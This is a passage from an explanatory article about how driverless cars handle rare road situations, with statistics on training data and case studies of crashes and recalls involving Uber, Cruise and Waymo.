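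The most useful definition of what counts as new for driverless cars may come from work on other software. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) counts only failures, and one of its definitions treats a failure as new only if existing fixes would not have dealt with it. Failures involving a mattress and a sofa are then the same kind if one fix covers both. The paper's method, tried on records of coding assistants, gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if developers check it after every test and stop as soon as it looks low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary statistical test.

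Both methods assume that observations are independent. That assumption fails when a snowfall, a street festival or Halloween exposes hundreds of cars on the same streets to the same unfamiliar situation at once.

### The curse of rarity

A company may record a rare situation and still fail to teach it to a network. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. For each sample, the training program calculates a gradient *X*, which indicates how to change the parameters to do better on that sample. It then averages the gradients of *n* samples:

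estimated gradient = (*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ) / *n*

Let ρ be the share of samples that are safety-critical, meaning crashes and near misses. Liu and Feng assume that the gradients of ordinary samples cancel out on average, so all the useful signal comes from the critical ones. The ordinary samples still add noise, because their gradients cancel only approximately in any finite batch.

A simplified case shows how bad this can get. Treat each gradient as a single number, equal to *g* for every critical sample and to either *g* or −*g*, with equal probability, for every ordinary one. The true average is then ρ*g*, which is tiny, while the variance of the estimate is about *g*²/*n*. Dividing the variance by the square of the average gives the relative variance:

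relative variance, using all samples ≈ 1 / (*n*ρ²)

If one sample in a million is critical, getting the typical error down to 10% of the signal would take 100 trillion samples.

Now replace the gradients of all ordinary samples with zero. The average stays the same, but most of the noise disappears:

relative variance, using critical samples only ≈ 1 / (*n*ρ)

The same precision now takes 100 million samples, of which about 100 are critical. Liu and Feng prove a more general version. If gradients are, on average, equally large for critical and ordinary samples, then:

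variance using all samples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using critical samples only

The obvious remedy is to train on the critical samples, which someone must first find. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Filtering only removes noise, so someone still has to record 100 million samples to get 100 critical ones, or create such events artificially. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) filtered data in stages, discarding the obviously safe samples before training a more careful classifier on the rest. This worked with more than 10,000 ordinary samples for each critical one, but they tested it on a simulated moon lander and a simulated walking robot, which are much simpler than traffic.

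The theory's weak point is its assumption that ordinary driving contributes nothing. That is plausible late in training, when the network has learned all it can from ordinary driving. Before then, the network learns a lot from ordinary driving that it needs in an emergency, such as how quickly the car can stop and how pedestrians move. In 2022 Liu and Feng wrote that driverless cars were still much less safe than human drivers and blamed the curse of rarity. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes shows that rarity did not prevent a large improvement on the streets Waymo serves, though the same may not be true of deaths.

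### Datasets of rare driving scenes

Researchers have responded by deliberately collecting rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's public set of 4,021 clips, most of them 20 seconds long, and illustrates the selection rule with 6.39 million miles of driving logs. Automatic filters searched the logs for scenes in categories such as construction, cyclists, vehicles cutting in and debris, and kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted about 30% of these, leaving 0.03% of the original mileage.

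These situations are less rare than they sound. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would drive about 3.6 of them in such situations. At 25 mph, that is equivalent to 26 clips, or one every two weeks. At the average American death rate, 6.39 million miles of driving would result in only 0.07 deaths. The dataset therefore covers the more common of the rare situations, while most of those that kill people are much rarer.

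The filters also depend on labels from Waymo's existing software, so they could easily miss an object that the software didn't detect. Searches with a language model and scenes picked by hand partly make up for this.

Xu and colleagues had people rate three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, with 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. They chose this over measuring how far a model's path was from the recorded car's, because a rare scene often has several good solutions. A model gets the rating of the highest-rated path that its own path comes close to. The score falls as the model's path moves away from the rated ones, but never below 4.

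The six outside models described in detail averaged between 7.54 and 7.99. These averages are a poor measure of danger, because a model that scored 9 in four-fifths of the scenes and the minimum of 4 in the rest would average 8. In a separate test, training on the rare clips raised a model's score on similar scenes only from 7.14 to 7.22. Models whose paths were closest to the recorded ones did not always get the best ratings, which is consistent with Nvidia's result with its safety reward. All these models only proposed a path for a recorded scene, so their errors could not compound. They are also research models that work from camera images, so their scores are not evidence about Waymo's taxis.

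Other datasets define rarity differently. *nuReasoning* (2026) contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds, with written reasoning about the scene, the right decision and what would have happened otherwise. According to the paper, current driving models that use language are brittle in such scenes. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces 1,000 nine-second scenes with bad weather, road closures and accidents. It also treats anything uncommon in its own recordings as rare. Because 88% of the scenes were filmed by day, this includes night driving, which is routine for taxi drivers.

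*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a more systematic rule for finding rare scenes. A language model lists the elements in written descriptions of scenes, and each element gets a higher score the less often it appears across the datasets. People then check the top-ranked scenes, and the researchers chose 1,000 of these. Because the rule scores elements separately, it would find a rare object, such as a camel, more easily than a rare combination of common objects, such as a stop sign on a hand-held pole.

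### Could there ever be enough data?

Koopman writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that they can't catch every edge case. He thinks what matters is catching enough of them, which is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on an online forum, goes further and argues that fixing problems as they come up will never bring the failure rate close to zero.

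Li and colleagues prove that, in a world that stays the same, the chance of a new kind of failure eventually falls to zero if the possible outcomes can be numbered one by one, though nobody can say in advance how long that will take. Meeting all million kinds in Koopman's argument would take about 14 billion miles. That is far beyond Waymo's total, but if Tesla's customers really drive the equivalent of 500 years every day, as the company says, they would cover that distance in about four months at an average of 30 mph. For a fleet of that size, the main difficulty is noticing the rare moments among billions of ordinary miles. The world also keeps changing, so new kinds appear while engineers are still working on the old ones.

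The best reply to Koopman's argument is that learning about one kind of situation can help with others. A car that has learned to avoid any large object in its lane doesn't need training examples of mattresses. If the million kinds of situation fall into families, and one fix works for a whole family, developers need fewer fixes than there are kinds.

| Kinds that one fix covers | Share of families met after 100 million miles | Miles between problems after fixing those |
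|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1,105 |
| 10 | 63% | 2,718 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 22 million |

The number of remaining failures depends heavily on how many kinds of situation each fix covers. If each fix covered 100 kinds, the heavy tail would hardly matter. But some fixes would cover fewer kinds than others. If just 1% of kinds were so unlike the rest that each needed its own fix, the car would still meet an unfixed one about every 110,000 miles, however well it generalised across the others. A car can also generalise wrongly, as when it treats a construction worker's sign like an ordinary stop sign. So not every kind needs its own data, but that doesn't show that the remaining failures would be few enough to end road deaths.

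Human drivers are further evidence that learning to drive doesn't require examples of every kind of rare situation. Liu and Feng note that people usually learn to drive in under 100 hours. At 30 mph, that is less than 3,000 miles, in which a learner would meet about three of the million kinds. Yet American drivers average 91 million miles per death, so they must handle nearly all the others without having trained on them. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see from the car.

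People can handle unfamiliar situations partly because they know about things like dogs and leashes from outside driving. Tech Brew (2026) reported that even a newly licensed teenager has an advantage over a driverless car in such cases. Training driving software on internet images and text is an attempt to supply the same background knowledge. Koopman objects that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, where a person would hesitate. Human drivers are also a limited model, since their driving comes with 36,640 deaths a year.

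Most novelty is harmless. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. A car could misidentify the ball and still drive past safely. If a car met something new every 1,000 miles, it would match the human death rate if one in 91,000 of these encounters killed someone. Waymo's three serious crashes in 271 million miles suggest that dangerous surprises are uncommon on its streets, at least with remote assistants to help. But cutting American road deaths to one a year would allow only one fatal encounter in 3.3 billion. Koopman's numbers also count only unsafe surprises, so pointing out that most surprises are harmless doesn't answer him.

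Whether data can suffice therefore depends mainly on how often a fleet meets a failure that its existing fixes don't cover, and how quickly that rate falls as miles accumulate in the same city, both of which could be measured. A steady fall towards zero would suggest that rare situations are few or that each fix covers many of them, while a plateau would suggest Koopman's ceiling. *Coverage Driven Metrics* recommends tracking surprises separately for perception and planning. It also warns that a million miles without a surprise means only that further searching has become expensive.

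Developers could measure generalisation directly by removing a whole category of situations from the training data, such as all encounters with animals on the road, and testing the car on that category. To account for harm, they could weight each unseen kind of situation by how much harm it might cause, as Pal and colleagues propose. Most of this would require operators' driving logs, including records of failures that didn't lead to a crash.

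## How rare situations have defeated driverless cars

Operators publish few of those logs, but accident investigations and recall filings describe some of the failures in detail. In some cases the software did not recognise what was in front of it, or failed to track events after a collision. In others it detected a hazard but responded too weakly, or misinterpreted a rule or gesture that people understand. A few faults stopped many cars at once. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, but it has the largest American fleet, so this is not evidence that its rivals do better.

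Some of these situations are not rare. A taxi fleet, for example, meets stopped school buses every school day. Such situations still count as edge cases in Koopman's later sense, which does not require rarity.

### Unstable recognition: the Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which at the car's speed put it roughly 350 feet away. A car braking hard from 45 mph on a dry road stops in about 100 feet.

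The software first classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a cyclist. *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash, explains that the software reset its tracking of her each time the label changed. This made her movement very hard to predict, because without the earlier positions, a woman who has walked ten feet towards the car's lane looks the same as a stationary object that has just appeared there.

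With 1.5 seconds left, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software, which had classified her as a stationary obstacle, planned to steer round her. It then identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the ADS not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the safety driver instead. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. If the brakes had taken hold one second before impact at a typical emergency rate, the car would have hit her at about 19 mph instead of 39.

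The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. The NTSB said an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had recently cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one.

People on foot were not unusual there. In a one-day city count requested by the NTSB, 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists used a 500-foot stretch of the road, though a nearby concert may have raised the numbers. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the technology of the time could have solved the problem.

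Newer systems have also failed to recognise obstacles and smoke. Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with objects such as chains and gates between 2022 and 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. After one of its vehicles drove into an active emergency, Zoox recalled more than a hundred in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

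### A wrong picture after a collision: Cruise in San Francisco

Uber's software tracked Herzberg badly but never lost her altogether, whereas Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian as another car hit her.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side when a light turned green in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes what followed, based on an investigation Cruise commissioned. The taxi's software predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and the taxi accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph while she was in front of it. She left its lane, but oncoming traffic made her stop in the next one. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she ended up in the taxi's path.

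The software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan on courses that led to a collision, but it apparently had no way to represent a collision between two other road users. It lost track of her during that collision. It then detected something in its lane and, as Cruise had programmed it to do, treated the object as a possible pedestrian. Braking had slowed the taxi by only half a mile an hour, to 18.6 mph, when it hit her. If the taxi had braked the instant she entered its lane, it would just have avoided hitting her.

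The taxi then stopped with her underneath. Because the software was not tracking her reliably, it misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull out of the traffic lane after one. It began contacting Cruise's remote staff, but the taxi moved before any reply came. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her 20 feet, until its slipping wheels triggered another stop. A side camera had part of her legs in view throughout, but the software did not recognise them. She survived with severe injuries.

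Better recognition would have helped, but the dragging could have been prevented more simply by keeping the car still after any collision that might involve a pedestrian until a person had checked. Koopman's longer *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the movement to a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed for safety, to get the car to a low-risk stopping place. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen to have the car pull over at once because the public and local officials had criticised its cars for blocking traffic.

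Cruise's leaders called the event "extremely rare" and an "edge case". Koopman replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. It happened again in the fatal Dallas crash of August 2026.

### Floodwater and freeway roadworks: hazards wrongly weighed

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

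Perception had done its job here. Slowing down is a sensible response to a large puddle, but a car at the edge of a flood has to stop. A planner that minimises expected cost can get this wrong if its costs are wrong:

expected cost of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × cost of that outcome)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software gives a 30% chance that the water is too deep. Stopping on a fast road has a harm score of 40, because another car might hit the taxi from behind. If the designers score entering deep water at 100, driving on has an expected harm of 30, so the car continues. If they score it at 1,000, the expected harm is 300 and the car stops. In a learned system, these scores may be implicit in the training examples, and few recorded drives show what happens to a car that enters a flood.

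Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the law requires one even if the company has already fixed the defect. Waymo restricted driving at times and places where flooding was likely on faster roads, and told NHTSA it was still developing a final remedy.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway roadworks, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a neighbouring lane as closed. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

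The first of those explanations involves the same kind of mistake as in the flood. A planner that penalizes hitting slow traffic heavily and passing between cones lightly may choose the closed lane, even though workers could be in it. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade recalled that construction signs, lights and police were in the distance when his car sped up.

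The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to recognise freeway roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside them.

### School buses, police hand signals and a traffic break

A school bus with flashing red lights is large, bright and presumably easy to detect. Drivers must stop for it and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA, a Waymo in Georgia stopped for one and then drove round its front. It passed close to students getting off, then passed the extended stop arm on the other side.

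The fault involved features that keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that a software release dated 20 August 2025 had changed how the ADS predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the ADS sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off, breaking a traffic law it had previously obeyed. Such side effects are hard to test for, because engineers have to check behaviour that they never meant to change.

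Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles the following month. But NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a different reason. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

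Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo did. The ADS had behaved better than any of them until a person gave it wrong information. But the design allowed one mistaken answer to set the car moving. Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus delays the car by about a minute, while passing it wrongly could kill a child, so the software should need much stronger evidence to pass than to wait.

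Another difficulty is that a police officer's signal stays in force after the officer is out of sight. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong on one of Waymo's November recalls, describes a car that correctly recognised an officer's signal to stop. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the software stopped applying the instruction. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction.

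AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the collision to 8 May 2026. It is apparently the same crash as the one in *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which happened in Austin that month at 8 mph and hurt nobody. Waymo wrote in that earlier report that its car stopped, then continued after cross traffic cleared, and mentioned that police were directing traffic, but not that an officer had told the car to stop. Anyone classifying the crash from that description could easily have missed the cause.

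Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian, and Waymo's dropped a police officer's instruction to wait within seconds of receiving it. People also forget things, but few drivers would forget such an instruction that quickly.

In November 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were creating a traffic break. In a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes to hold everyone back, for example while a crew clears debris. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake. If so, it didn't recognize why they were driving slowly, which a human driver would normally infer from the flashing lights and the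 empty road ahead.

### The San Francisco power cut and the Wuhan stoppage

All the failures so far began with one car misjudging its surroundings, even if other cars later made the same mistake. A common-cause failure can stop much of a fleet at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The software had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

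Waymo's cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up, Smart Cities Dive reported, and Waymo eventually instructed the fleet to pull over and park. Each request was reasonable, but the company could answer them all only if the cars did not all need help at the same time.

Suppose 500 cars each need a worker's help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. About four workers would be busy at any time, so ten would be enough. Now suppose a blackout makes each car request help after every ten minutes of driving. Ten workers can still answer only 600 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer every 50 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 40, so about 400 of the 500 cars are stationary at any moment. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate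 how brief requests for help at each junction can immobilise most of a fleet.

Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could decide for themselves what to do. That should help in the next blackout, but not with a fault in the operator's own systems. Engadget reported one such malfunction in Wuhan, China, which stopped at least 100 driverless taxis in the middle of the road.

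A stationary driverless car can block a fire engine or an ambulance, though it rarely kills anyone directly. Before the Cruise crash, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes. If a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, crash statistics would not include the death.

### Repairs that did not hold

Unlike human drivers, a whole fleet of driverless cars can learn from one car's mistake. In June 2026, Waymo updated all its driverless cars for roadworks in two weeks. But this only reduces deaths if the updates work, and several of Waymo's have been incomplete.

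| Problem | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Software update, finished 17 November 2025 | Most incidents in NHTSA's investigation came after this date |
| Floodwater | Limits on places and weather, from 20 April 2026 | Waymo paused service in four cities in May after cars entered flooded areas |
| Freeway roadworks | Driving restrictions, then better awareness of closures, after the April incidents | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
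| Freeway roadworks | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026 | Eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November |
| Closed freeway lanes | Tighter driving limits, 6 November 2026 | Three more incidents on 9 November |

SFist (2026) reported that the May pause covered Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, and that Waymo took its cars off freeways in several other places a day later. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. The autumn incidents in the table come from Rivers, and Tiền Phong reported the change of limits on 6 November.

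On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. CBS News reported that the department cited the traffic break on Interstate 280 and three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The department said these incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May incidents, and despite an earlier restriction. Waymo, which had offered freeway rides for only a year, then stopped them nationwide. It replied that the Route 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

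Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers found on 30 November that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One recall deals with police hand signals. Waymo had completed that update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The update came six months after the Austin collision. The other recall deals with closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy, so for now the cars stay off freeways.

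The record on school buses is harder to interpret. Waymo said in 2025 that its update made the cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 by late January. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

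NHTSA's reason was that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. This shows that the problem persisted, but the update may still have helped. The first known incident from the original fault was on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before Waymo finished the update, and the query came about 50 weeks after it. If just over half the incidents happened after the update, the weekly rate fell by more than 80%. If nine-tenths did, it rose by about 44%. Allowing for the growth of the fleet would make the later rate per mile look better, while allowing for the summer holidays would make it look worse.

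The problem may also have persisted for new reasons. The car in Austin that passed a bus on a remote worker's advice either did not have the original fault or would have passed the bus without it. A parent would see both incidents as the same failure, but they are separate failures under Li and colleagues' definition because the fix for the first did not cover the second.

That makes these repairs some of the best public evidence on how much of the long tail each fix covers. A person who knows that a road is closed will stay out whether signs, cones or patrol cars mark the closure. Waymo's cars entered closures marked by signs in April and by cones in May. In the autumn, after a June update intended to improve recognition of roadworks in general, they entered closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The update apparently covered fewer kinds of closure than its designers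 hoped. But the filings list only failures. Waymo's cars may have handled thousands of other closures correctly, and without that number nobody outside the company can tell how much the update helped.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argued in June, before the autumn incidents, that Waymo had kept driving after quick fixes for floods, school buses and roadworks, and that all three had failed to prevent further incidents. He thought a company that put safety first would have started a rapid review after the first roadworks incident on 11 April instead of waiting for five more. He also asked whether end-to-end learning had made faults harder to repair. The filings don't show whether it had. The school-bus fault shows that a change to one learned or programmed part can disrupt another, but this can happen in a modular system too.

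Fixing one problem can also create new hazards. If Koopman is right about why Cruise's car pulled over so quickly, an attempt to stop cars from blocking traffic contributed to the worst injury in the company's history. Waymo's school-bus failure also came from a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way.

### Does an incident without injury predict deaths?

Waymo argues that the school bus incidents are weak evidence of danger. It told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions, and that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while a car passed a bus. On this view, a car that broke the rule would still brake for a child who stepped out. The overall crash record gives this some support, since the same fleet has far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do.

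The opposite answer is that each incident removes a layer of protection, and the outcome then depends on the remaining layers and on luck. The law makes drivers wait for school buses because a child can appear too late for anyone to stop, as the Santa Monica collision showed. According to Claims Journal, one of the Austin violations happened while a student was crossing the road. The car that the San Antonio flood swept away happened to be empty, but the same error might have killed anyone riding in it.

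Harmless incidents are most useful as a warning when the same error could plausibly kill in slightly different circumstances. Cruise's often-cited history is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for using harmless incidents to predict serious ones. Its cars had blocked roads for months before one hit a fire truck in August 2023 and another dragged a pedestrian in October. The cars that blocked roads had not lost track of a pedestrian, as the car in October did, so counting them would not have revealed that fault.

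Driving at speed into roadworks meets that condition. Waymo's filings and the reports on them list 24 such incidents on freeways in 2026, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, with no injuries. If each had a 1% chance of killing someone, there would be a 79% chance of no deaths in 24 incidents. If each had a 10% chance, there would still be an 8% chance of no deaths, which is too high to rule out a 10% risk at the usual 5% threshold. The evidence is weaker still because at least 15 of the 24 incidents happened on three days, and several cars that met the same roadworks on the same night were not independent tests.

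If each of these incidents had a 1% chance of killing someone, the expected number of deaths would be 0.24. A fleet of 4,000 taxis that each covered 50,000 miles a year would drive 200 million miles, and American drivers average about 2.2 deaths over that distance. Waymo's cars could therefore have this fault and still be much safer than human drivers. If the chance were 10%, the fault alone would cause about 2.4 deaths and cancel the advantage. If every car in the country had the fault at the same rate per mile, even a 1% chance would mean about 4,000 deaths a year.

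## Protection against situations missing from the training data

Waymo's repairs all came after something had gone wrong on a real road, but a car that meets a situation for the first time needs protection that is already in place. Engineers can try to add such situations to the training data in advance, or they can accept that some will be missing and limit the harm when the car handles one badly.

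### Searching fleet logs for rare scenes

A large fleet records many rare scenes without anyone noticing, so the easiest way to widen the training data is to search the fleet's logs. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues published the criteria they used to search Waymo's logs. The criteria include flooded roads and route changes caused by construction closures, and in 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over failures involving both. The criteria were for a research dataset, so they don't show what Waymo's taxis trained on. But Waymo's researchers had clearly thought of these situations and knew how to search for them, and that was not enough to prevent the failures.

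A search rule also finds only what its author describes. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) tested a rule that picked out objects by their predicted size. Training on the results improved detection of large vehicles, but the rule missed objects that were rare in other ways. A broader search, which combined signals from the data with signals from the model, did better. When it was combined with a method for learning from unlabelled data, the detector needed 16% of the human labels to match one trained on a fully labelled dataset, on both common and rare objects. Searching therefore saves a lot of labelling work, but it can't find a scene that no car has recorded.

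### Generating scenes that no car has recorded

Learned world models can supply some of the situations missing from the training data. A world model is a network that generates what a car's sensors would record in an imagined scene and predicts how the scene would change as the car moved. Waymo (2026) built one on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the traffic, or change what the car does. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

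Waymo gave no figures for how much this improves its driving, but Nvidia did for a similar system. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from recorded drives with labelled lane and vehicle positions. A language model rewrote the description of each drive to change the weather or the time of day, and a video model generated the new version. The lanes and vehicles stayed in the same positions, so the original labels still applied. Another model discarded the 3% of videos that had visible faults.

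The researchers then trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with and without the additions. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and each is the best its method achieved.

| Training data | Lane detection in rain | Lane detection in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips only | 0.458 | 0.524 |
| Plus simple image filters that imitate weather | 0.483 | 0.551 |
| Plus generated video | 0.506 | 0.573 |

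Generated video improved the scores by about 10% in rain and 9% in fog, although simple filters achieved about half that improvement. With 20,000 real clips, the gain in fog shrank to 2.4%. Adding more generated data sometimes made results worse. On Waymo's public dataset, one measure of object detection rose from 0.446 to 0.459 when the researchers added one generated clip for every two real ones, but fell to 0.439 when they added one for every real clip.

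These experiments changed how a road looked but not what a driver should do on it. Fog, for example, doesn't change where the lane is. A flood is harder to teach because the right action changes too, and a generated video of a flood isn't labelled with that action. About two months after Waymo showed its generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars drove into the flood in San Antonio. According to the recall documents quoted in KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the software was trained on generated floods. If it was, the training either didn't cover fast roads or rewarded the wrong response.

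Engineers also have to think of a scene before they can request it. A world model can generate an elephant, but an engineer who has never thought of a hopping kangaroo will not ask for one. Generating scenes at random would produce some that engineers had not thought of, along with a great many that could never happen.

### Vision-language models that interpret the scene

A car could also cope with a scene missing from its driving data by using knowledge learned from other data. A vision-language model has learned from pictures and descriptions of fires, floods and parades, even if no test car has encountered one. Waymo feeds the output of such a model into a faster network, while Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* writes a short explanation before it plans a path.

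Nvidia measured the benefit by having its models propose six paths for each recorded scene, then averaging the distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six over about six seconds. Explaining first cut this distance from 0.834 to 0.794 metres (5%) in ordinary scenes and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres (13%) in difficult ones. The larger gain in difficult scenes is encouraging, because reasoning ought to matter more there. But a version that wrote only a brief label for its manoeuvre reached 0.928 metres in those scenes, so about half the gain did not need a full explanation. The test is also easier than real driving, where a car has to choose one path without knowing which of the six is best.

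In simulation, the version with explanations left the road less often than the version without them, but it had close encounters that were its own fault about as often, once every 0.87 km compared with once every 0.86 km.

Writing an explanation also takes time. Nvidia kept the whole process under a tenth of a second, but only on a powerful processor. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's released code took about four seconds to produce a single path on one of the company's smaller machines. A car at 25 mph travels nearly 150 feet in that time. The paper calls this delay impractical for real-time driving, but points out that a slow model can still supervise a fast one. Such a supervisor could keep a car out of a street where a vehicle is burning, but it would be too slow to help when a child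 runs out from behind a van.

A vision-language model may also misinterpret what it sees. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate", and that a car has no refresh button. A model that mistakes a flood for a wet road can still explain its interpretation fluently, so a fluent explanation doesn't guarantee that the interpretation is correct.

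### Detecting that a scene is unfamiliar

A human driver who sees something odd often slows down before working out what it is. Software can do this only if it has some signal that the scene is odd, but neural networks often produce high-confidence outputs for scenes unlike any in their training data.

Novelty detection, which researchers usually call out-of-distribution detection, scores how much the current scene differs from the training data. Engineers can also estimate a system's uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but networks that learned from the same data may all give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is a less reliable sign that the answer is right.

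With any such score, engineers have to choose the level at which the car reacts. A lower level catches more dangerous scenes but also makes the car react to more harmless ones. Suppose a car meets one dangerous unfamiliar scene every 1,000 miles and checks its surroundings once a second. At 25 mph, it makes 144,000 checks for each such scene, so even a tiny false alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each dangerous scene.

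The table compares two hypothetical detectors. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar scene, the weaker detector scores the unfamiliar scene higher 95% of the time, and the stronger detector does so 99% of the time. The calculation assumes that scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of the same width.

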